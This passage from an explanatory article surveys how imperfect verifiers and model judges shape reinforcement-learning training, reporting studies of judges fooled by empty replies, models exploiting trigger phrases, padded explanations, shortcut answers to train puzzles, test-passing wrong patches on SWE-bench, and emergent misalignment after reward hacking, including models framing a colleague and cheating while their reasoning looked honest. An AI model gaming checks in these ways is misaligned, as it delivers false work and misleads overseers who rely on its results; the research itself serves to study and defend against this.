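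Now assume two principles: society should rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers it, and each person should have the final say on whether they read the book. Ann and Ben both prefer Ann's reading it to Ben's reading it, so the first principle ranks "Ann reads" above "Ben reads". Under the second principle, Ben's right to decide ranks "Ben reads" above "nobody reads", and Ann's ranks "nobody reads" above "Ann reads". The ranking is circular, so every outcome is worse than some other.

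A proof checker can use three comparisons to confirm that the circle exists, and persuasive writing can't change that result. But the checker can't determine which assumption to give up. Of two philosophers who accept the theorem, one may conclude that society should ignore preferences about other people's reading, and the other that personal rights have exceptions.

The translation still improves the argument. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if individual and social preferences both obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Someone who rejects the weighted sum now has to say which axiom is false. Proof software can also show that an axiom is unnecessary, because the proof still passes without it.

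However, the reasons for believing the axioms are still written in prose, and a persuasive system can make a doubtful axiom look obvious. It can also put the controversial part into a definition, where a reader may not look for it. The checker will accept the resulting theorem just as it accepts Sen's, so a person has to notice that the new theorem is trivial.

### Rubrics and model judges

Most open-ended work, such as medical advice or an essay, has no theorem to check, so developers have used rubrics to extend automatic rewards to it. A rubric lists criteria, for example that an answer about chest pain should tell the reader when to call an ambulance. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is their weighted total. Developers also use model judges to compare free-form answers with a reference answer when simple text matching would reject too many correct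 ones.

These judges make the reward automatic, but they respond to language, so a system can again gain approval through the way it writes, sometimes by writing almost nothing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that they discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was producing short phrases that only announced a solution, and the judge marked them as correct even though it had been given the correct answers.

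The researchers then tested judges on five sets of questions, using ten replies with no content, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or a generic opening phrase. The judges should have rejected all of these replies.

| Judge in Zhao and colleagues | Contentless replies accepted, average | Worst combination of reply and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
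| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM 7B, trained to resist | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Larger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) judged well and accepted fairly few empty replies, but acceptance rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason before deciding and taking the majority of five attempts together had erratic effects. This raised the 7-billion model's average acceptance from 12.8% to 87.6% on a set of school arithmetic problems, but lowered the 72-billion model's from 51.4% to 5.3% on a set covering many subjects.

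Targeted training worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judge, Master-RM, rejected nearly all the empty replies and still agreed closely with people about real answers. But the test replies resembled the fragments in the training data, so a different trick might still fool it.

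Later work gives reason to doubt that it would. Li, Wu and Liu, whose results Gupta and Joshi report, searched each judge's own likely outputs for text that would flip its verdict. The search raised false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 pairs of judge and dataset. Those rates are an upper bound. More realistic additions to an answer succeeded 27.5% to 58% of the time on judges built from Llama models and at most 23% of the time on those built from Qwen and Gemma models. After the researchers trained judges to reject the text they had found, a new search still produced rates between 8.75% and 31%.

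A verifier can reduce errors by leaving less for a model judge to decide. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that operate simulated phone apps. Ordinary code checks which actions the agent took, in what order and when, and a model judge assesses only flexible content such as the wording of a message. On 450 runs that people had labelled, this combination agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it accepted were successes. A model judge that assessed whole runs without the code checks agreed 72% of the time, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were successes.

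In search tasks, the agent's final message was the only action that counted. Although the judge had only a small role, an agent learned during training to exploit it by filling that message with increasingly complex code-like text that contained no answer, which the judge accepted. Froger and colleagues added a check on message style, which stopped this behaviour in their later experiments.

Rubrics split a vague judgement into smaller ones, but the smaller ones can still be difficult. Gupta and Joshi report that a weak judge, measured against a panel of frontier models, wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, 18 judges had balanced accuracies between about 56% and 85%, where guessing would give 50%. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. In one analysis, nine frontier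 judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

A better judge also can't fix a rubric that omits something important. In the medical and science experiments, a strong judge applied the criteria without the weak judge's growing errors, but other judges comparing whole answers without the rubric preferred the model from before training on 78.4% of prompts. Using judges that reason at length did not solve the problem of persuasion either. When Liu and colleagues trained models against such judges, the outputs also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used as their standard of quality, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark judged by a model.

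## Training a model against a verifier

When developers use a verifier's verdicts as a training reward, the verifier's mistakes affect the model as well as the scores, because the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever the verifier accepted. Some mistakes only slow training, while others teach the model to stop doing the task.

### One step of RLVR

A training step starts with a problem, such as a sum or a programming exercise. The model writes several responses, which differ because it picks each word partly at random, and the verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. The training software then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each response did than the rest of its group. The usual formula comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Gupta and Joshi write as

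A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε).

r_i is the reward for response i, the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Advantages further from zero have a stronger effect.

Suppose the model writes eight responses and the verifier accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each accepted response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected response gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

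The formula depends only on whether the verifier accepted a response, not on whether the response is correct. If one of the two accepted responses is wrong, it also gets +1.73, so training reinforces it as strongly as the correct one. The error also weakens the reinforcement of the correct response, which would have received +2.65 if the verifier had accepted nothing else. In a false negative, the verifier rejects a correct response, which then gets −0.58 like any wrong one, so training discourages it.

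If the verifier accepts all eight responses, or none, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. A model that has learned to satisfy the verifier every time therefore learns nothing more from it.

The Allen Institute for AI introduced the term RLVR with its Tülu 3 models in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek popularised the method with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. The rewards took little compute and needed no human labels, and many researchers also thought they were hard to game. Gupta and Joshi cite a survey that argued a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker, and a paper that called exact matching against an answer key unhackable. They point out, however, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

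### A simple model of verifier errors

Let ρ+ be the false-positive rate and ρ− the false-negative rate. If a verifier has ρ+ = 0.10 and ρ− = 0.20, a wrong response earns an average reward of 0.10 and a correct one earns 0.80. The difference is 0.70, and in general it is

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−.

Only this difference guides training, because subtracting the group's mean removes any reward that correct and wrong responses receive alike.

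Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for a model trained with GRPO. They follow p, the share of the model's responses to a problem that are wrong. On average, a correct response's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²,

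where η sets the size of the training steps. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model gives some correct and some wrong responses, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong responses die out. If J is zero, the verifier accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and training has no direction. If J is below zero, the verifier favours wrong responses and they take over.

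According to this analysis, as long as J is above zero, its value affects how fast the trained model learns but not what it eventually learns. When half the responses are wrong, the model learns about 70% as fast with the J = 0.70 verifier as with a perfect one, and more training can make up for the difference.

The prediction assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is correct, not on its wording, format or subject. It also assumes that training can continue indefinitely and that nothing else influences the model. But many developers add a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, with more wrong responses remaining when the verifier's J is smaller. If the model never produces a correct response, training has nothing correct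 to reinforce, whatever the sign of J.

### Random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the result of each problem's tests as the truth and flipped it at random at chosen rates. They used groups of eight responses and no KL penalty, and each run lasted 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

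| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training, in Rad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved whenever J was above zero, barely changed when J was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when J was just below zero. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy verifiers would eventually have matched the perfect one, and Rad and colleagues do not claim they would.

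Of the two verifiers with J = 0.3, the one with false positives did worse, and the formula accounts for this. When 87% of responses are wrong, as they were at the start, the verifier that makes only false negatives accepts about 4% of responses, so σ is small and J/σ is about 1.5. The verifier that makes only false positives accepts about 74%, and J/σ is about 0.7. But once nearly all responses are correct, J/σ is higher for the verifier with no false negatives. False positives may therefore do more harm than false negatives mainly on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

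Other experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey show how much random error training can tolerate and where the simple model breaks down. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems even though researchers had flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though J was 0.4.

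Models can also improve when J is zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same test from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why Qwen improved. A detail of the training algorithm may have amplified a useful habit the model already had of reasoning in the style of computer code, or the model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8%. A rising score on an old test is therefore weak evidence that the verifier is good.

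### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real verifiers often make the same mistake whenever a response has a certain property. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call these errors systematic, and they added several to an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they could always check the true answer. They trained two models for 500 steps with each version of the verifier.

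| Planted error in Egashira and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B correct | OLMo3-7B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
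| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered scores by at most a few points in most cases, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The systematic false negative did almost no harm, because the models learned to avoid the format that the verifier rejected. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer it classified as English. Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though more slowly.

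The systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier accepted near misses, the models learned to produce them, and by about step 50 the verifier was accepting almost every response. From then on nearly every advantage was zero, so training gave the models almost no signal for becoming more accurate.

The two keywords had different effects because each came with different behaviour. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of working that was mostly correct, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling Python code and then gave an arbitrary number as its result, so it unlearned the arithmetic.

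Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that all responses containing the trigger would have received from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. They then used three-word phrases as triggers, and four examples show how the outcome depended on both this value and how often the phrase appeared at the start.

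| Phrase that the verifier always accepted | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The model never learned to exploit the phrase "let me verify". The phrase was fairly rare and came with worse answers than average, so the model stopped using it while learning to do the sums. It ended up about as accurate as a model trained with a perfect verifier. With "reason step by", which was twice as common, the model learned to repeat its instructions over and over instead of answering.

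A trigger can also fail because the model doesn't produce it. "Python" had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote the word during training. The base models also stopped exploiting "python" when the verifier accepted it only half the time. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that can't fully explain it, because conditional advantage depends on the true answers and not on how often the verifier errs. A correct answer still earned a reward every time, so answering correctly may have become the better strategy once the model could do the sums.

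These results show why J, measured before training, can be a poor guide. A rare trigger adds very little to the false-positive rate at first, so J can be close to 1 until the model learns to use the trigger. The size of the error region can also be a poor guide. OLMo ended up less accurate when the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer than when it accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start.

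Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect verifier every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. A 32-billion-parameter model followed the same patterns, but the task was still arithmetic with errors the researchers had chosen.

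### Training against the wrong explanation

Verifiers that check only a final answer do not test the reasoning behind it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program can score the explanation exactly. The model reads about a request, such as an AI agent's attempt to use a tool, and explains why a set of rules allowed or blocked it. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role and the destination of the data. There are 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for software to test them all and identify which features were enough to determine the decision. An explanation gets a high true score when it cites the features that mattered and leaves out the rest.

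The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this exact verifier and against several flawed ones, and recorded the true score throughout. The true score started at 0.731.

| Verifier in Arunkumar and colleagues | True score after training (one value per run) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Uses an outdated rule set with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |
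| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads each feature at random 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |

The verifier that checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision could not penalize extra features, because adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The model learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features in one case where three had determined the decision. In the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. With the verifier that checked only the decision, the model was already right almost every time, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

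The outdated rule set did little harm because it still ranked most explanations correctly, and GRPO learns mainly from the ranking within a group. The random errors did about as much damage as the padding. They added a lot of noise, since a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features affects about 80% of responses. But a developer would be more likely to notice the random errors. When the error rate was 30%, the noisy verifier gave a score of about 0.46 to a model whose true score was 0.64, while the verifier that rewarded padding gave a near-perfect score to a model that had become worse.

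Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of explanations with known true scores and counted how often it scored the worse one higher. The verifier that checked only decisions did so 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the one that rewarded padding did so 21% of the time. In their main set of runs, this error rate predicted much of the damage after they adjusted for steps that taught the model nothing. Relative to their error rates, verifiers that tended to overrate explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that tended to underrate them.

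The researchers repeated the padding experiment with other software, models and settings. The flawed verifier reduced the true score in all 10 runs, and by more than two standard errors in 7, but the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. None of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. One result suggests that the problem may grow with a model's ability. A model that started at 0.672 lost almost nothing to the flawed verifier, but it lost 0.087 after more preparatory training had raised its starting score to 0.764. All these models were small and explained the same kind of rules, so the test is promising but not established as a way to screen verifiers.

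### The pattern across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi find the same broad pattern in their survey of 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the model can't exploit tend to have limited or gradual effects. For example, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that naturally incomplete test suites accepted some wrong programs, but that training did not make those programs more common.

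Errors that a model cannot exploit can still lower its accuracy. In one experiment, researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model had produced. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more answers, by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

Whether a model finds an exploitable error depends partly on its earlier training. In one study, researchers first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps of RLVR, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to hack, and their performance levelled off.

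The evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Some Qwen models had probably seen popular test problems in advance, which makes their gains hard to interpret. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on a single task or a few models. No study trained agents on long tasks with imperfect verifiers. The difference between the effects of random and exploitable errors has a clear explanation and appears in several independent experiments, but nobody has measured how large these effects are in the most capable systems.

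### Why the training record cannot reveal the problem

Arunkumar and colleagues could see the padding because they knew the true score. Developers usually see only the verifier's verdicts. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of a model's responses early in training, and 10% of those are wrong. Later it accepts 80%, and 40% of those are wrong. The reward has risen by 20 percentage points, while the share of responses that are both accepted and correct has fallen from 54% to 48%.

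In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive when this happens. They separate two effects on the share of errors among accepted responses. First, common errors receive more total reward, which pushes the model towards producing more of them. Second, a change that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones may make accepted errors even more likely. This second effect can also work against the errors, so their share doesn't have to grow.

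They also prove that no program can reliably detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even if the record contains every response, verdict and parameter. Two cases can have the same model, problems and verifier, but with every accepted response correct in one and some wrong in the other. Training uses only the verdicts, so it produces the same record in both cases, and no analysis of that record can tell them apart. For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer errors without risking fewer correct responses.

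The proof assumes that developers have no other information about correctness, but they usually have some. A programmer who reads an accepted program may see that it only works for the tested inputs. Moya and colleagues recommend collecting such information through audits, which establish whether some of the accepted responses are really correct. They use the results to adjust each training step, and in their experiment with a language model, this reversed a decline in correctness. Training with audits needs less trusted judgement, but it still needs some, because someone or something has to judge the audited responses.

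### Effects beyond the task

A model that learns to game its tests may also behave worse elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in the instructions or through invented documents such as articles and blog posts. They then trained the models on coding tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat went on to behave badly in tests unrelated to those tasks. "Emergent misalignment" means harmful behaviour like this, which appears across unrelated situations although nobody trained for it directly.

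Outsiders could not repeat this exactly, because Anthropic's models and training systems are not public. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) attempted a replication with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They used two Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and two GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The training tasks were programming-contest problems, scored by software with three deliberate weaknesses. In one version, the researchers described the weaknesses in the instructions but told the model not to use them. In the other, they trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents about the weaknesses and gave it no hints in the instructions.

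In the version with instructions, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. In the version with training on documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did. Misbehaviour outside the task was less consistent. The researchers saved a copy of each model just after cheating peaked and averaged its rate of misaligned behaviour over six tests. The most misaligned models scored between 4.0% and 6.4% in the version with instructions, and the Olmo models scored between 5.7% and 12.8% after training on documents.

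The highest average, 12.8%, comes mostly from one test, which measures whether a model will frame a colleague. The model with that average did so 65% of the time, but averaged about 2.4% on the other five tests. To see how much of the misalignment came from cheating, the researchers repeated the training with the weaknesses removed. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was clearly more misaligned when it had been able to cheat. The result for the 7-billion-parameter model was less certain, because its misalignment rose slightly even without cheating.

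The invented documents may also have contributed. Anthropic found that they did not increase misalignment by themselves, but Golechha and colleagues found that they did in two of the four models, before any reinforcement learning. When the researchers accidentally combined documents and instructions, three models became more misaligned and the largest GPT-OSS model became less so. Their work supports the claim that reward hacking can spread into other misbehaviour, but not that it usually does.

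Anthropic's best-known remedy is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The idea is that a model with permission to cheat can learn to cheat without also learning to disregard what people want. Anthropic reported that this reduced misalignment even when the model still learned to cheat. In the experiments at the AI Security Institute, however, an instruction to cheat produced the highest average misalignment. When a reader raised this conflict in the comments on the post by Golechha and colleagues, the reply was that low rates and wide error margins made it hard to draw conclusions from those experiments. Inoculation prompting also doesn't stop the cheating, so developers would still need a better verifier to get correct work.

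Golechha and colleagues also looked at the reasoning that models wrote before submitting their code. In some runs, a model tried to solve the problem honestly in its reasoning but then submitted a cheat. This happened more often in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model when the researchers used a stronger KL penalty. A monitor that searches the reasoning for signs of cheating would miss these cases.

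## Tests and answer keys that accept wrong work

In most of the experiments above, researchers introduced the verifier's errors on purpose. The tests and answer keys that developers use in practice also contain errors. Some accept wrong work, some reject correct work, and some are stored where the tested system can read or change them.

### What a set of tests leaves open

Suppose a function must return whether a year from 1 to 9999 is a leap year, and a programmer writes three tests, for 2023 (no), 2024 (yes) and 2025 (no). A function that returns yes for every multiple of 4 passes all three, but it wrongly returns yes for 2100. A function that returns yes only for 2024 also passes, but it wrongly returns no for 2028.

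There are 2^9999 possible functions that return yes or no for each of 9,999 years. Each test on a new year halves the number that would pass, so three tests leave 2^9996, and it would take 9,999 tests to leave only the right one. Many real programs accept inputs of any length, so no finite set of tests can check everything they do. A formal specification can cover every input at once, but most software doesn't have one.

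Extra tests help most when they cover inputs a program is likely to get wrong. The multiple-of-4 function gets only 75 years wrong, including 1900 and 2100. A hundred tests on randomly chosen years would miss all 75 about 47% of the time, while one test of 2100 would catch the mistake.

### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

A model can sometimes pass a check just by repeating the examples it received. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and labels each as eastbound or westbound, and the model must find a short rule that explains the labels. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

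The same rule can be written in many ways, so the verifier applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether each gets the right label, instead of comparing the answer with a stored one. "Train0 goes east" therefore passes too, although it isn't a rule and implies nothing about any other train.

Helff and colleagues detected such answers by renaming the trains and cars while keeping their colours and other properties the same. If train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, the puzzle is logically unchanged, and the rule about red cars still gives the right labels. The answer that names train0 fails because no train has that name. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one.

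The researchers used 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty and varied GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

| Model in Helff and colleagues | Shortcuts, basic and easy (of 500) | Shortcuts, medium (of 250) | Shortcuts, hard (of 250) | Hard puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
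| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Shortcuts were most common on hard puzzles, where GPT-5 nano used them 74% of the time. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini used more shortcuts but also solved more puzzles properly. Some answers openly listed the eastbound trains. Others were written as rules but named individual cars, and a hurried reader could mistake these for real solutions.

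Helff and colleagues connect the shortcuts with RLVR because no model they classed as trained without it used any. But the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-3 were both trained with RLVR and used no shortcuts, although OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, used 13. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, with the verifier as the only difference between the two runs. In the copy rewarded on the original puzzles, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the copy rewarded on the renamed puzzles, the two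 scores stayed together throughout. The experiment covers only one run of each kind on one type of puzzle, but so large a difference is hard to explain by anything except the verifier.

Renaming works here because a train's name has nothing to do with its direction. It would not catch an answer that listed each eastbound train by its colours and lengths, since renaming doesn't change those. Testing the answer on new trains would catch many such lists. In other tasks it can be hard to find a change that shouldn't affect the correct answer. A leap-year function, for example, has to give different answers for different years.

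### Tests that miss wrong programs

Ordinary test suites accept wrong programs even when nobody is trying to game them. HumanEval, a set of Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021, became a standard measure of models' programming ability. In 2023 the EvalPlus project expanded its tests about 80-fold. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered models' scores by up to 19 to 29%, depending on the number of attempts allowed per problem. The project also found errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions.

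*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a preregistered experiment from July 2026, measured how such gaps affect a model in training. It used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 250 simple problems from MBPP, another set of Python exercises. In one arm, the model was rewarded for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per problem. In the other, it was rewarded for passing the tests that EvalPlus had generated for the same problems, about 105 per problem. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps, and all the models were scored with the generated tests on problems outside the training set.

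The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points and regularly rewarded wrong code. Models trained with them still finished only 0.20 points behind on the held-out problems, and the statistical upper limit on that gap was 0.75 points. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that the generated tests rejected, about 48% contained real bugs, and the others failed because of quirks in the test suites. In two further model families, the share with real bugs was 45% and 63%.

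The likely reason is that these errors had no shared trigger for the model to learn. The wrong programs were varied, looked like honest attempts, and already appeared in the model's output before training. Training for twice as long did not make them more common. The models were small and the problems short, so the result does not show that weak tests are safe for a model that can work out what the tests don't check.

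The researchers also found a way to identify weak tests before training, using little compute. They had the model write 16 solutions to each problem and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. The problems with high counts were largely the ones whose tests later rewarded the most wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### Attacking the tests on purpose

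Repairs to real software are harder to test than solutions to short exercises. In SWE-bench and the collections modelled on it, each task contains a bug report or feature request from a public project, and the system must write a patch (a change to the project's code). The tests come from the project developers' own change, which serves as the reference fix. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks that people screened for quality.

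In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined how easily a model could pass these tests with a patch that didn't solve the problem. A model wrote up to three such patches for each of 49 tasks. Rajan ran them against the tests and compared each one that passed with the reference fix on 6 to 12 further inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix on any of those inputs.

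Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported 14 successes (28.6%), and other papers still repeat figures from that version. The later version corrects the count because three of the 14 tasks had passed only with the reference fix itself. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of tasks on average over three runs. One patch in the audit applied the required settings only to the file names that appear in the tests.

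These percentages depend heavily on the definition and the attacker. A patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. Counting only differences on a case described in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. Both attackers could see the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which a model in training could not. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%.

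Models also submit wrong patches that pass the tests when nobody has asked them to cheat, though less often. Rajan checked 873 patches from the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model whose developers kept only examples that passed the tests. Of these patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case in the bug report. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and a second model reviewing the same cases agreed on 6.4%. The audit confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed on the leaderboard of DeepSWE, a newer benchmark. No person checked these verdicts, and the method counts only the errors it can demonstrate.

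Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found a much higher rate in SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 repair tasks made for training. Of the distinct passing patches that a 9-billion-parameter model wrote, 26.1% broke behaviour that both the original code and the reference fix got right. Part of the difference from Rajan's figures may come from using a weaker model and counting duplicate patches only once.

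It is harder to tell how much weak tests inflate published scores. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But most of the hackable tasks were easier to pass, honestly or not. Rajan still found a modest effect after adjusting for this and combining three runs of the attacker.

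### Checks that leave out the request

Some verifiers check only a condition attached to the task, not whether the task was done well. IFBench adds conditions such as "include exactly five numbers" to ordinary requests and uses a program to check only those conditions. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one such request with little more than five digits. The response received full credit for meeting the condition, but three AI judges rated it 2 out of 10. The same judges gave the model's answer 9.33 when the request had no condition.

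Training on this kind of check makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters in five configurations. The models' average score for meeting conditions rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while an AI judge's average rating of how well they answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

To address this, the researchers add a small bonus for responses that are about as probable as those the model wrote before training, with probability measured given the request without its conditions. With the bonus, the quality rating stayed at 4.59, but the score for meeting conditions rose only to 34.6. The bonus needs an upper limit because rewarding probability alone taught models to repeat predictable phrases. It also gives the model a second proxy to satisfy, since a probable response isn't necessarily a good one.

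### What hidden and generated tests add

Developers often hide the tests so that a system can't write code that fits only the tested cases, but hiding the tests doesn't make them more thorough. SWE-Gym's tests were hidden from the model that wrote the patches, and more than a quarter of the model's distinct passing patches were still wrong. During training, a system can also learn from the pass/fail results which mistakes the hidden tests miss.

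Generating more tests addresses the gaps directly. Zhang and colleagues turned inputs that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests, covering 143 of the 512 tasks in one of their training sets. These tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing. But in the two runs compared, a model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than one trained without them.

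Scores on other benchmarks did not change detectably either. But those benchmarks use ordinary tests, so they could not show whether the model wrote fewer wrong patches that pass. Zhang and colleagues mention that Arctic-SWE reports gains from stronger tests on 4,889 tasks, though only from single runs. So far, generated tests have been more useful for correcting inflated scores than for producing better models.

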